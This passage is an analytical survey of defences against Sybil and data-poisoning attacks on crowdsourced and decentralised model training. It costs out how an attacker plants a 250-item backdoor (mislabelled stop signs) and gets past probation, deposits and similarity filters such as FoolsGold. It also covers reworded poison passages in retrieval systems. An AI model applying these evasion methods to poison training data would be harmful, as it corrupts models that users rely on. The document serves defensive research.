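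The method depends on *D* being small. The researchers checked this on a year of votes from Digg, a news site, with about 500,000 users and 45 million votes. Even for a reader whose tastes only one user in a hundred shared, fewer than five voters covered 60 per cent of the stories. If all users had voted equally often, about 240 voters would have been needed. In simulations with 10 billion fake votes and an average of 1,239 honest ones on every story, about 12 per cent of recommendations were bad, or 4 per cent if the reader had used the system for a month before the attack began. The protection came from a few extremely active honest users. The damage falls in proportion as each of them votes more, but adding more users like them hardly helps.

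The number of fake votes on an item still needs some limit, so Yu's team suggested making each identity's computer solve puzzles every week. This limit can be looser than the one the influence limiter needs, because fake identities that no longer vote on current items don't count towards *M*.

Both algorithms also need the user to find out afterwards whether a recommendation was good. A reader knows this after reading a story, but a project that trains a model on a poisoned label may never learn that the label was bad. The validator in the Covenant-72B run tested how updates changed the model's error, but a backdoor barely affects the error on ordinary data, so the contributor who planted it could still get a good score.

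### Probation for training data

A data project can still apply the principle that new identities start with little influence. The simplest way is to quarantine a newcomer's items, keeping them out of the training set until the account has a track record. This gives the project time to ban bad accounts before training on their items, but it doesn't stop an attacker who is patient enough to send good items during quarantine and bad ones afterwards. That is one reason to hold everybody's items for a while, as Carlini and colleagues suggested for Wikipedia's snapshots.

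Projects more often hold back individual contributions than contributors. *Common Voice* (2019) describes listener votes that apply equally to a speaker's first clip and thousandth. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a wider mix of checks on chatbot conversations written and rated by over 13,500 volunteers. Several users reviewed each opening prompt before anybody could reply to it, and the software removed messages that several users had flagged as spam.

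OpenAssistant also kept records of its contributors. Writers received many of their points only after others had judged their work, and could lose points for spam. Moderators had a "Trollboard" that ranked users by the complaints and negative ratings against them, and could delete everything a user had written. Köpf and colleagues found that the board helped a few moderators watch thousands of users. But points brought status, not influence, so a newcomer's accepted message counted as much in the dataset as a veteran's. Anybody could also open an account and review, so an operator with enough accounts could approve her own prompts or push an honest writer up the Trollboard.

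Test questions with known answers avoid this problem because the project doesn't need other contributors to judge the result. If the road sign project made one in every twenty photographs a test, and deleted all of an account's work after one wrong answer, each false label would have a 5 per cent chance of being caught. By the calculation used earlier for patient attackers, the operator would do best to submit about 20 false labels per account, and she would need about 35 accounts to place 250. That would cost her $2,100 if she earned each account's record by hand. The tests would also take up a twentieth of every honest contributor's work.

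The 5 per cent figure holds only if the tests include the kind of item the attacker falsifies. Suppose she mislabels only stop signs with a small yellow sticker. Unless a test photograph shows that sticker, she can pass every test. An operator with many accounts may also notice that certain photographs recur, and work out which ones are tests. The survey *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) describes a scheme that disguises test questions and assigns them partly at random for this reason. Ratings often have no known answer to test against.

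A third option is to weight each contributor's answers by their record. Many such methods estimate the right answers and the contributors' reliability together, giving more trust to people who agree with other trusted contributors. According to *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021), most of these methods assume that contributors mean well and make random errors, and they can perform poorly when some contributors lie on purpose. *Sybil Defense in Crowdsourcing Platforms* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with five workers, three of whom belong to one attacker. The attacker's accounts mostly agree with each other, so a majority vote adopts their answers. An honest worker who got all six questions right scores only two out of six, while one of the attacker's accounts scores six despite getting most questions wrong. Weights calculated from these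 scores would give the attacker even more influence in the next round.

A safer weight would use only answers that the project has checked itself. It could also give no credit for easy answers, as DSybil does. Heron7's operator earned her record on 200 photographs that two other accounts had also labelled, and most of her labels presumably made no difference to the result. If only labels that settled a disagreement and later proved right had counted, two evenings would not have been enough for her or for an honest volunteer.

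### Behaving well, then attacking

No fixed probation period stops an operator who behaves well until the project trusts her and then attacks. Yu and colleagues considered trusting identities after ten good votes but rejected the idea, because an attacker who knows the rule will cast ten good votes and then cheat. If the site ignores votes cast during probation, users don't even benefit from those ten.

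Dues can deter this only if they cost more than one betrayal is worth. In Friedman and Resnick's game, a betrayal is always worth 1, so the players can set the dues to match. In a data project, a betrayal's value depends on how many bad items a trusted account can place before the project stops it. Take the backdoor that needs 250 items and is worth $10,000 to the attacker. By the earlier estimate, a trusted account costs her $60.26 if she completes probation by hand, or $0.26 if a program does it. The table shows what the attack costs if the project never recovers the items.

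| Bad items a trusted account can place | Accounts needed | Cost, probation by hand | Cost, probation by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | $60 | $0.26 |
| 50 | 5 | $301 | $1.30 |
| 10 | 25 | $1,507 | $6.50 |
| 1 | 250 | $15,065 | $65 |

Heron7 is in the first row. To deter her through probation work alone, the project would have to require about 1,000 hours of honest work from every newcomer. Reducing what a trusted account can get away with would work better, but the attack would still be worthwhile unless the project stopped each account after a single bad item. If a program can do the probation work, the requirements don't come close to deterring the attack in any row.

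Defenders used to rely on attacks taking a lot of manual work, which was partly why Yuan and colleagues left strategic attackers out of their study. That was reasonable in 2017, but current AI models can label photographs, transcribe speech and write sensible answers well enough to pass many projects' checks. In 2023, Köpf's team suspected that some OpenAssistant volunteers had automated their entries. A project could set probation tasks that AI still does badly, but it would need a reliable way to mark them and would have to replace them as the models improved.

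The project does at least keep the correct labels an attacker submits to earn influence. An operator who needs 25 accounts at 200 labels each leaves it with 5,000 correct labels and 250 false ones. Those 5,000 labels would dilute the poison in an attack that depends on controlling a share of the data, but they do little against a backdoor that needs only a fixed number of items. The influence limiter's method of balancing harm against help also fails against such a backdoor, because 5,000 correct labels for ordinary signs don't make up for a car that fails to stop at a sign with a sticker on it.

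The theory of dues was about ordinary, selfish players who hope to stay. Friedman and Resnick assumed that players don't know when they will leave, because a player who knew would have no reason to behave well in the last round. An attacker who plans to place 250 items and then leave does know. The model allows for a few malicious players, but the dues don't stop them and only keep everyone else cooperating despite their presence. Probation, like bans, should therefore work better against someone who wants to keep influencing a dataset or a ranking for years.

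### The cost to people who contribute once

Honest newcomers must also earn influence, and many of them never come back to use it. *Neyshekar* (2026) compares its new collection of Persian speech with the Persian part of Common Voice, whose validated recordings come from 4,338 contributor identifiers, with a median of 8 clips each. The middle half of contributors gave between 5 and 20 clips, 63.9 per cent of all contributors gave less than a minute of speech in total, and the most active one gave 20,949 clips.

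If Common Voice released a speaker's clips only after their 21st clip, about three quarters of these identifiers would never have contributed anything. With heron7's threshold of 200, the share would be higher. Some of these identifiers probably belong to the same people, so the true share of one-time visitors is lower. A probation rule would also affect people with several identifiers, unless they started logging in.

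The project would lose little audio. The less active half of the identifiers account for at most 8 clips each, or about 17,000 together, which is fewer than the most active speaker recorded alone. Measured by hours, the collection is as concentrated as if 70 people had contributed equally. But a speech recogniser needs many different voices, which thousands of people reading up to eight sentences each can provide and one person reading 20,000 can't.

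How much a probation holds back depends on how a project finds its contributors. The Neyshekar collection has only 190 contributors, but the median contributor gave 129 clips, and a 20-clip probation would have held back little more than a quarter of the contributors. Average contributions differ just as much between languages within Common Voice. In version 17.0, according to *Data Quality Issues in Multilingual Speech Datasets* (2025), the 1,131 Kinyarwanda speakers averaged 2.11 hours each, while the 92,325 English speakers averaged 0.04 hours, or about two and a half minutes. A half-hour probation would equal about a quarter of the average Kinyarwanda speaker's contribution and about twelve times the average English speaker's.

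Young collections have the most to lose. Pashto had nine speakers in version 17.0. *From Scarcity to Scale* (2026) reports that it had 6,654 by version 24.0, and that contributions were even more unequal than in Persian. Nearly every Pashto contributor had therefore joined between the two releases. Turnover was far above the level at which the dues model's theorem applies, and there were hardly any established members for newcomers to pay dues to.

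Some people will also leave because they dislike being under suspicion. Friedman and Resnick cite a newspaper account of an online support group for parents of premature babies, which found that one member had invented her story. The group began checking that members really were parents, and the atmosphere put some newcomers off. Uniform dues are also flawed when people differ, because a level that drives away contributors with little time may still be too low to deter an attacker with a lot to gain.

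A project can check one-time contributors' items instead of waiting for the contributors to build a record. For Persian, trusted listeners would need to hear at most about 61,000 clips to check the first 20 from every identifier. At five seconds a clip, that is around 84 hours of listening, which a few dedicated volunteers could manage. But an attacker who opened 10,000 accounts and sent 20 clips from each would add 200,000 clips to the same queue, more than three times the number to be checked from all existing speakers, and honest newcomers would have to wait behind them.

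## Charging contributors through fees, deposits or computing work

Probation requires work from newcomers, but a program can now do much of that work at almost no cost. A project can instead set the cost of replacing an identity directly, by charging each new identity a fee, holding a deposit that it keeps if the data turn out to be bad, or requiring computing work. The requirement must be high enough to deter an attacker but low enough for honest volunteers to accept.

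### Entry fees

In Friedman and Resnick's game of cooperation, an entry fee removes the need for newcomer dues. A player who cheats and then changes names has to pay again, so the others can treat newcomers well without encouraging cheating. A fee also wastes less than a slow registration process, because the money goes to someone else, while the time spent registering benefits nobody.

The group could return the money by sharing each period's fees among everyone who played in the previous period. A player who keeps one name for an average length of time would then recover the whole fee. But some players would stay just to collect the payments, and people who knew they would leave soon would lose money. A data project can also only pay accounts, so an operator with a tenth of the accounts would collect a tenth of all the fees, including those she paid.

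If the group keeps the fee or gives it to charity, a player's expected payoff over a whole stay is

*V*/α − λ*F*

where *V* and α are, as before, the average payoff and the share of players leaving per period, *F* is the fee and λ is how heavily the player feels the loss of a unit of money. Friedman and Resnick take α as 0.1, so players stay for ten periods on average and can expect at most 10 from full cooperation. Poor players have a λ of 1 and wealthy players a λ of 0.01.

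A wealthy player gains 1 from cheating and feels a fee of *F* as a loss of 0.01 × *F*, so the fee must be at least 100 to outweigh the gain. It must be about 111 to allow for the one-in-ten chance that the cheat leaves before needing a new name. Poor players would stay out, because they would pay 100 to receive only 10. The most they would pay is 10, which a wealthy player feels as a loss of 0.1, leaving nine tenths of the gain from cheating. In this example, no fee both admits the poor and deters the wealthy. Friedman and Resnick expect that the best fee will often exclude some honest people and still fail to deter the richest cheats.

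Fees work better when everyone has similar means. Schneider and Taudien (2024), in *Credit and Anonymity*, modelled borrowers who can default on a loan and return under a new account. The account fee must be at least as large as the gain from defaulting, and no larger than the account is worth to an honest borrower. For a loan of the ideal size, and with the values they use to illustrate another part of the model, the fee must be between 1.11 and 3.53 times the cost of the loan if the money is lost. If the platform shares the fee among accounts in good standing, the range widens to between 1 and 12, because a defaulter also gives up future payments. The best fee supports larger loans than the best reputation system does, even for borrowers with the highest reputation. But the model ignores differences in people's ability to pay, which cause the problem in Friedman and Resnick's example.

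Volunteers' willingness to pay probably limits the fee more than their wealth does. If a project accepts ten items per account and catches nine accounts in ten before training, an attacker needs 250 accounts to plant the backdoor. If the backdoor is worth $10,000 to the attacker, the fee has to be at least $40 per account. The median contributor to Common Voice's Persian collection gave 8 clips, so that fee would have come to $5 per clip, which hardly anybody would pay.

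### Deposits

A deposit, or bond, is easier on honest contributors than a fee because they get it back, but somebody has to decide who has misbehaved. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because a fee needs no central authority to judge anyone's conduct.

Harris and Waggoner (2019), in *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, tried to make deposits work without such an authority. Their scheme runs as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out by fixed rules. It works as follows:

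1. The creator publishes a model that already gives reasonably accurate answers.
2. A contributor submits an example with a label, and pays a deposit. The model immediately learns from the example. The deposit is higher if somebody else has updated the model recently, which makes a burst of bad data expensive.
3. After a waiting period, perhaps a week, the contributor can ask for the deposit back. The contract runs the current model on the example. If the model gives the same label, the contract returns the deposit and adds one verified contribution to the contributor's record.
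4. If the model gives a different label, other contributors with verified contributions can claim parts of the deposit, in proportion to their share of all verified contributions.
5. After a longer wait, the creator can take whatever is left, and eventually anybody can.

The model that contributors are training is also used to check their data before a deposit is refunded. Harris and Waggoner expect other people to notice a false label and submit the right one during the waiting period, so that the model has learnt the correct answer by the time the original contributor asks for a refund. If the wait is too short, an attacker gets the money back before anyone has corrected the label, but a long wait also ties up honest contributors' money.

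Honest contributors also lose their deposits when they are right and the model is wrong. This is most likely with unusual examples, which are often the most useful for training. It's safer to submit examples that the model already labels correctly, and Harris and Waggoner acknowledge that this could bias the model towards what it has already learned. Ambiguous examples are also risky. A reviewer who calls a film "okay" may be neither happy nor sad, but the contributor has to choose a label and stake money on it.

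An attacker can use a backdoor to exploit a rule that refunds deposits when the model agrees with the contributor's labels. Suppose heron7's operator submits images of stop signs with a yellow sticker and labels them as speed limit signs. If the attack works, the model learns to label such signs the same way, so its predictions match her labels when she requests her refunds. She recovers every deposit and gains a record of verified contributions. Other contributors can stop this only by noticing the sticker and submitting enough correct labels for the same kind of sign.

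The contract bars contributors from claiming their own forfeited deposits, and the proportional rule limits what they can recover through a second account. An operator whose other accounts have a fifth of the verified contributions can reclaim a fifth of each lost deposit, and may get more at the end, when anyone can claim the remainder.

*Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain* (Harris, 2020) simulated the deposit scheme with three simple models and three tasks: spotting fake news, telling cycling from running in fitness data, and judging whether film reviews were positive. An honest and a malicious participant started with equal balances. The malicious one always gave the wrong label and was willing to pay deposits about twice as large, but it submitted data only once an hour, while the honest one submitted every ten minutes. Participants could claim refunds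 after one day, and either could claim leftover deposits after nine days.

In every simulation, the honest participant made a profit and the malicious participant lost money, including most or all of it in the film review task. Most of the models stayed accurate, but the accuracy of one model on the fitness data fell sharply several times before recovering. While a model is corrupted, its predictions can contradict correct labels, which allows the malicious participant to claim part of the honest participant's deposits.

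These results depend heavily on the honest participant checking the model's accuracy on a separate test set and submitting less when accuracy was low, which a casual volunteer is unlikely to do. Harris left the case of a much richer attacker to future work. Harris and Waggoner had already conceded that a "wealthy and determined agent" could corrupt a model, though users could go back to an earlier version.

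Harris and Waggoner also proposed a version with an outside judge. A sponsor puts up a reward and commits to a hidden test set, and the contract reveals a random tenth of it at the start. Contributors stake money on their updates, and afterwards each gains or loses according to how much their update changed the model's error on the rest of the test set. The contract treats every update as a separate participant, so contributors gain nothing by splitting work between accounts. This would work well against an attacker who wants to make the model worse in general, but it could miss a backdoor for the same reason as the validator in the Covenant-72B run.

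### How large a deposit must be

Suppose a project catches each bad item with probability *d* before it returns the deposit, and removes the item. An attacker who wants *n* items to survive then forfeits *nd*/(1 − *d*) deposits on average. If the goal is worth *v*, the deposit on each item has to be at least

*D* = *v*(1 − *d*) / (*nd*)

For the 250-item backdoor worth $10,000, the required deposit is $40 per item if the project catches half of all bad items, and $360 if it catches a tenth. *Quantum-Resilient Decentralized AI Economies* (2026) similarly concludes that paid computing tasks need larger stakes when checking is weak, and that these stakes also keep out honest participants.

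At $360 per clip, the Persian volunteer with 8 clips would have to deposit $2,880. If the project wrongly rejected one good clip in a thousand, the expected loss would be $2.88. A deposit therefore costs much less than a fee for people who have the money, but it is just as much of a barrier to those who don't. A company could pay deposits on its users' behalf, as Harris and Waggoner suggest, but it would then have to vet their data itself.

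Contributors also pay blockchain fees, which are not refunded. In May 2019, adding one short film review cost 19 to 26 US cents, so adding 250 reviews would have cost about $48 to $65 before any deposit. That is many times the price of a few phone-verified accounts, and honest contributors pay the same rate as attackers.

*TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes deposits for human annotators, who would lose money if their work scored badly. Automated checks, language models and human experts would judge the work, and the votes of people with more money at stake would count for more. The design is meant to give correct results even if up to 30 per cent of participants are hostile. But weighting votes by stake gives a rich attacker more say over who loses a deposit, including whether the attacker does.

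### Work that others can repeat

Shared training has an advantage over data collection here, because a project can check a participant's work by repeating it. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a training method built around such checks, for volunteers who train on shared public data without a trusted central server.

At each step, a public random number determines which examples each machine must use. Each machine computes its gradient and publishes a digital fingerprint of it before the results are combined. The combining rule limits how far any one gradient can pull the average. The machines then jointly draw another random number that picks a few of them as validators and assigns each a machine to check, so attackers can't tell in advance at which steps they will be checked. Each validator repeats the assigned machine's calculation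 and reports any mismatch. After a report, the other machines repeat the calculation too, and ban the reported machine if the report was true or the validator if it was false.

The researchers first trained an image classifier on 16 machines, 7 of them hostile. These 7 behaved normally for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step, for example by reversing their gradients or training on false labels. The other machines usually banned them all within 150 steps. The model recovered quickly from every attack tested when the researchers used two validators per step, which took an eighth of the computing power, and strictly limited each gradient. In a larger test on a language model, 31 of 64 machines were hostile, and the rest banned them all within 100 to 150 steps. The team ran that test only once for each of two attacks because of the expense.

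In all these experiments the list of participants was fixed at the start and could only shrink, so a banned attacker could not come back. For open projects, Gorbunov and colleagues add a probation period for newcomers. A new machine computes gradients as usual and publishes their fingerprints, but the others leave its gradients out of the average. It becomes trusted once randomly chosen validators have approved *T* of its results. One missing or false result leads to a ban, before or after that point. The number of machines on probation can't exceed half the number of trusted ones, and other newcomers wait in a queue.

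This makes it pointless to spread one machine over several identities. If an attacker divides a machine's time equally between two, each has a correct result ready only half the time and passes all ten checks with probability 1 in 1,024. The attacker can expect about 0.002 trusted identities, compared with 1 from using the machine honestly for one identity. An attacker's influence is therefore roughly proportional to the computing power they control. That power must stay somewhat below half the total, because hostile validators can save effort by approving each other without checking.

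A banned attacker can always return by serving another probation. If *k* of *n* machines act as validators at each step and a share *h* of all machines is honest, an honest validator checks any given machine with probability *kh*/*n* per step. An attacker who cheats at every step gets about *n*/(*kh*) bad gradients in before being banned, and needs about *Tn*/(*kh*) honest steps to become trusted again. The attacker must therefore compute about *T* honest gradients for each bad one. Adding validators doesn't change this ratio, since it shortens the probation as much as it speeds up the ban. With 16 machines, 9 of them honest, two validators and a *T* of 10, the attacker would do about 142 steps of honest work for every 14 bad gradients.

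Gorbunov and colleagues did not test the newcomer rule, since no machine joined partway through any of their reported experiments. They call it a heuristic, and their mathematical guarantees cover only a fixed list of participants. They suggest choosing *T* so that the model can recover from an attack before the attackers return, and they estimate suitable values from how fast it recovered in the fixed-list experiments. The rule also discards newcomers' gradients, which is the most wasteful kind of dues in Friedman and Resnick's model.

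Repeating a calculation exactly is hard because different graphics cards round numbers in a different order and get slightly different gradients. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this for companies that pay somebody else to train a model. The researchers measured how far honest results differ across ten types of card, and their method rejects only larger differences. None of the attacks they tried got through. The method wrongly rejected under 0.5 per cent of honest work when the settings stayed the same, and at most 1.1 per cent when the researchers reused the limits for other settings. The checks added 14.3 per cent to the computation. The provider also pays a deposit, which has to cover the computing costs it could save by cheating, the checkers' pay and anything else it might gain. Whoever sets the deposit therefore has to guess how much a backdoor is worth to the attacker.

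### Why this doesn't carry over to human data

Anyone with the model, the examples and the program can recompute a gradient, because these fully determine it. Su and colleagues therefore require the customer to publish the dataset and every detail of the procedure before training starts. A project cannot work out from what it already holds which of two answers a person prefers, how a Kabardian speaker pronounces a sentence, or whether a newly reported event took place. If it already had the answer, it would need the contribution only as a test. It can ask other people, but then it needs to know that they are independent of the contributor.

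Recomputation also can't detect poisoned training examples, because it only checks that a participant did the assigned work. If the shared dataset contains 250 poisoned web pages, a machine that correctly trains on them will produce the gradient the validators expect.

A project that can't repeat the work can still require contributors to do unrelated computation. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) describes such a protocol, SyDeLP, for participants who train on private data. Each model update must come with a *proof of work*, evidence that the sender has completed a long calculation. Its steps must be done in order, so extra processors can't speed up a single proof, but others can check the result quickly. The calculation also depends on the sender's key and the latest entry on a blockchain, so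 people can't reuse proofs or prepare them in advance.

The work gets easier for participants with good records. A filter compares all the updates and discards those that look abnormal. Each accepted update adds one point to the sender's score, and each rejected one subtracts a point, down to a minimum of zero. A participant with score *s* in a run of *R* rounds has to do only a fraction

((*R* − α) / (*R* − 1))^*s*

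of the starting amount of work. Here α is a setting of at least 1 that controls the discount, unrelated to the α in Friedman and Resnick's game. With 100 rounds and an α of 2, the work falls to about 60 per cent after 50 accepted updates. A participant who changes keys loses the discount.

Attackers can also earn the discount by sending good updates, then use the computing power they save to support more identities. The formula limits this growth to a factor of α over the whole run. If the filter can handle 40 hostile identities and α is 2, the protocol is safe only against an attacker who starts with enough computing power for 20. A larger discount for honest participants therefore reduces the computing power an attacker needs.

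The published experiments tested little of this. Mosqueda González and colleagues trained a spam detector for text messages over 100 rounds with 100 participants, 33 of them malicious. They scored the detector on a combination of how much spam it caught and how often it was right. SyDeLP kept this score close to its level without an attack in a wider range of cases than two earlier defences did. But with all three defences, the score fell almost to zero when the fake participants flipped the labels in their data and each sent a different update. Of the attacks tested, flipping labels is the closest to submitting false labels to a data project. The number of malicious participants was also fixed, so the experiments tested the filter more than the effect of requiring computing work. The researchers left tests of the blockchain and of the attack that exploits the discount to future work.

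### Who pays, and how rich an attacker can be

| Charge | What honest contributors give up | What it assumes about the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | The whole fee, however little they contribute | The goal is worth less than the fees for all the identities needed |
| Deposit | Use of the money until the check, and all of it if the judge is wrong | Forfeited deposits would cost more than the goal is worth, and the attacker can't sway the judge |
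| Computing work | Electricity and machine time, with slow machines at a disadvantage | The attacker's computing power stays below a set limit |

Whether fees and deposits deter an attacker depends on what the attacker's goal is worth, which a project can only guess. The limit on an attacker's computing power is easier to state but no easier to enforce, since an attacker can rent machines. It also protects small projects least. The Covenant-72B run averaged about 24 participants a round, so an attacker who added 25 participants with similar computing power would have had a majority. An attacker would need to add far more in a run with thousands of participants.

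Any of these charges large enough to stop a well-funded attacker would probably stop most unpaid volunteers first. Paid annotation projects have a better option. They can hold back wages as a deposit, so contributors need no savings to join. Suppose the road sign project paid $60 for the first six hours of labelling but released the money only after checking the account's later work. An operator whose program did the labelling could replace a banned account for about 26 cents, but each ban would also cost her $60 in lost wages. Honest annotators would have to wait for their pay too, which is hardest on those who most need it.

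## Recognising one operator behind many accounts

Fees, deposits and computing work make joining more expensive for everybody. If a project could tell which accounts belonged to one operator, it could ban all of them after catching one, without raising the expense of joining for everyone else.

If a project catches a tenth of all bad items, a patient attacker needs about 72 ten-cent accounts for the 250-item backdoor, which cost $7.20. If the project also recognises accounts that share a phone, and removes them all when it catches one, an attacker who runs five accounts per phone, with ten bad items from each account, will lose all five more than 99% of the time. Running one account per phone works better but requires 72 phones. At $20 a phone, the attack costs about $1,450.

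Linking raises the replacement cost from *c* to *c* + *v*, where *v* is the cost of making a new account look unrelated to the old ones. In this example *v* is $20, or 200 times the price of the account. If the operator could disguise her phone for a cent, linking would raise her replacement cost by only a tenth.

### Participants who push a model the same way

In federated learning, a project can look for participants whose model updates are suspiciously similar. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest participants, each holding images of a single digit. They then added fake participants who held images of 1s labelled as 7s. One fake made the model read 35.9 per cent of 1s as 7s, and two raised this to 96.2 per cent. Only one honest participant had any 1s, so two fakes could outweigh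 it. Accuracy on the other nine digits hardly changed.

The team's defence, FoolsGold, assumes that fakes with a common goal resemble each other more than honest participants do. In each round, the server takes these steps:

1. It adds up all the updates each participant has sent so far. Single updates vary by chance, but the totals show which way a participant keeps pushing the model.
2. It compares every pair of totals by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Parameters with a strong effect on the model's output count for more.
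3. It finds each participant's highest similarity to anybody else.
4. If A's highest similarity is lower than B's, the server multiplies A's similarity to B by the ratio of the two. This "pardoning" protects an honest participant who happens to resemble a fake, since the fakes usually resemble each other even more.
5. It gives each participant a weight *w* of 1 minus their highest remaining similarity, then divides all the weights by the largest, so that somebody always keeps full influence.
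6. It replaces each weight with ln(*w*/(1 − *w*)) + 0.5, cutting off the result at 0 and 1, and multiplies the participant's update by it.

At the standard setting, the last step turns any weight below about 0.38 into 0 and any weight above about 0.62 into 1. Suppose two fakes have a similarity of 0.95, an honest participant has a similarity of 0.6 to one of them, and a fourth participant resembles none of the others. Both fakes have no influence after this step. The honest participant keeps 99 per cent of their influence, compared with about a tenth without pardoning.

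FoolsGold can be used without knowing how many fakes there are, and it works better when there are more of them to compare. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the 2020 version of the work by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, reports that it stopped 990 fakes from overpowering ten honest participants. In tests with five fakes, the attack succeeded on fewer than 1 per cent of the targeted images, even when all the honest participants held similar data. Multi-Krum, an older defence that discards the updates farthest from the others, did badly when each honest participant held images of only one digit, because the honest updates differed so much that it discarded them and kept the fakes.

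An attacker with only one account can get past FoolsGold, because there are no other fake accounts for it to resemble. In one test on records of network intrusions, the algorithm penalised an honest participant for resembling the attacker. Fung and colleagues recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence against lone attackers. When they added Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, the combination stopped a lone attacker and a group of five fake accounts at the same time, which neither defence did alone.

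An operator who returns after each ban also looks like a lone attacker, since only one of her accounts is active at a time. The 2020 paper lists participants who leave and rejoin as a separate threat, and FoolsGold covers only fake accounts that stay. A server could keep the summed updates of each participant it bans and compare newcomers' updates with them, but the researchers didn't test this. FoolsGold also requires the server to see every participant's update, which the optional encryption in Google's early system for Android phones would have prevented.

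### Fakes that vary their updates

An attacker who knows how FoolsGold works can try to make the fake accounts look different. Fung's team tested pairs of fakes that added opposite noise to their updates, which made the updates look unrelated but cancelled out when the server combined them. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the model's parameters equally. It failed when the server compared only the most influential tenth, because noise there would have interfered with the attack itself. When the server compared only the top 1 per cent, honest participants seemed to be colluding and the model became less accurate.

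A more patient attack did get past FoolsGold. The fake accounts measured how similar their updates were, sent poisoned ones only when the similarity was below a chosen limit, and sent noise the rest of the time. FoolsGold caught them when the limit was above 0.27, but not when it was 0.01. Fung and colleagues estimated that at the lower limit the attacker would need at least ten fakes for each honest participant with opposing data, compared with just over one without a defence. At ten cents an account, the defence raises the price of overcoming each opposing participant from a little over ten cents to at least a dollar. The attacker also has to guess how many of these participants there are.

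Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, adapted FoolsGold for networks with no central server, in which each computer averages its model with its neighbours' models. An operator can spread her fakes so thinly that no honest computer has two of them as neighbours to compare. Computers using the adapted version, SybilWall, therefore also pass on records of the models they have received from others. Each record carries its sender's digital signature, so a malicious neighbour can't alter it to make two honest participants look alike.

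In tests with 99 honest computers, attackers with fewer fakes did better than attackers with many. That removes much of the reason to create fakes, but it doesn't stop a lone attacker. Backdoors also slowly grew stronger during training, and Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping once the model's accuracy levels off. They identified deliberately varied updates as a weakness but didn't test them. They also assumed an attacker lacked the resources to train a separate model for each fake, which they acknowledge wouldn't hold for a click farm, a business with large numbers of devices. Nobody joined or left during their experiments, so they didn't test what happens when operators come back after a ban.

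The SyDeLP experiments did include varied updates, and all three defences failed against fakes that combined them with flipped labels.

### Fake passages in different words

The simplest way to find related accounts that contribute text is to look for copied passages. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested how well this works when a language model rewords each copy. They studied retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up passages before answering a question, so the poison was in the collection it searched rather than in its training data. Spotting fakes is similar in both settings, but the results may not carry over exactly.

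For each question, the researchers had a small open model write six passages supporting the same false answer. In one version the passages were almost identical, and in the other their wording varied. A filter that measured how many words two passages shared caught every group of near-copies and none of the varied groups.

A second filter used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) and flagged passages whose embeddings were very similar. It caught all the near-copies at every setting. The table shows how it did on the varied groups in a test with 500 questions, and how often it wrongly matched two legitimate passages on the same topic.

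| Similarity needed for a match | Varied fake groups caught | Legitimate pairs wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |

Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one multiplied false alarms by nine, and 14.2 per cent of the varied groups still went undetected. The paper's abstract attributes the ninefold increase to catching that last 14.2 per cent, but the results show that catching nearly all the groups meant wrongly matching 12.1 per cent of legitimate pairs, about 60 times the rate at the strictest setting.

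Varied passages were also more convincing. Lee and Kim gave a 72-billion-parameter model the six fake passages and four others, two of which supported the right answer. The model gave the attacker's answer 22.8 per cent of the time when the fakes were varied and 4.0 per cent when they were near-copies, presumably because differently worded passages look more like independent sources. An attacker on a retrieval system therefore has two reasons to vary the text. The benchmark doesn't measure whether variety also makes training data more persuasive.

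### Using friendships to limit fakes

A project can also look at who knows whom. An operator can create thousands of accounts and list them as each other's friends, but each link to an honest person requires that person to trust her. Relatively few links therefore connect the fake accounts to everyone else, however many accounts she creates.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) limits the number of fake accounts that honest users accept by sending "random routes" through the network of friendships. Each user makes a fixed, random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one, so a route that arrives from a given friend always leaves by the same link. Two routes that travel along the same link in the same direction therefore stay together from that point on.

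An honest user decides whether to accept a stranger by checking whether the stranger's routes cross the user's own. The routes of two honest users usually cross if they are long enough, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. In a simulated network of a million people, about 2,000 steps were enough, and honest users rejected only a few per cent of other honest users.

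A fake's route can meet an honest user's route only by crossing a link between the operator and an honest person. All the fakes' routes that cross the same link then follow the same path, and differ only in how many steps they have left. If routes are 2,000 steps long, at most 2,000 distinct routes can cross each link, and SybilGuard lets only one identity register for each route. An operator with one such link can therefore get about 2,000 fakes accepted, and one with 500 links can get as many accepted as there are honest people. Above roughly 15,000 links, SybilGuard no longer guarantees any limit.

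*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduced the number of fake accounts accepted to about ten per link by using many short routes instead of long ones. The operator would then need nearly 100,000 links to match a million honest users. The paper also proves that this approach can't be improved much further, because any method of its kind must accept some fakes for each link.

If an operator spends *L* to win each honest person's trust, SybilLimit makes each accepted identity cost at least about *L*/10. This helps against someone who wants to outvote everyone else, but it does little against the 250-item backdoor, because ten accounts with 25 items each would be enough if the project caught none of them. One careless friend could let in all ten. Banning an account also leaves that friendship in place, so the operator may be able to bring in another identity through it. Researchers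 have since described an attack on SybilLimit that relies on such replacements. A project would have to hold people responsible for the accounts they let in, which would make honest members wary of vouching for anyone.

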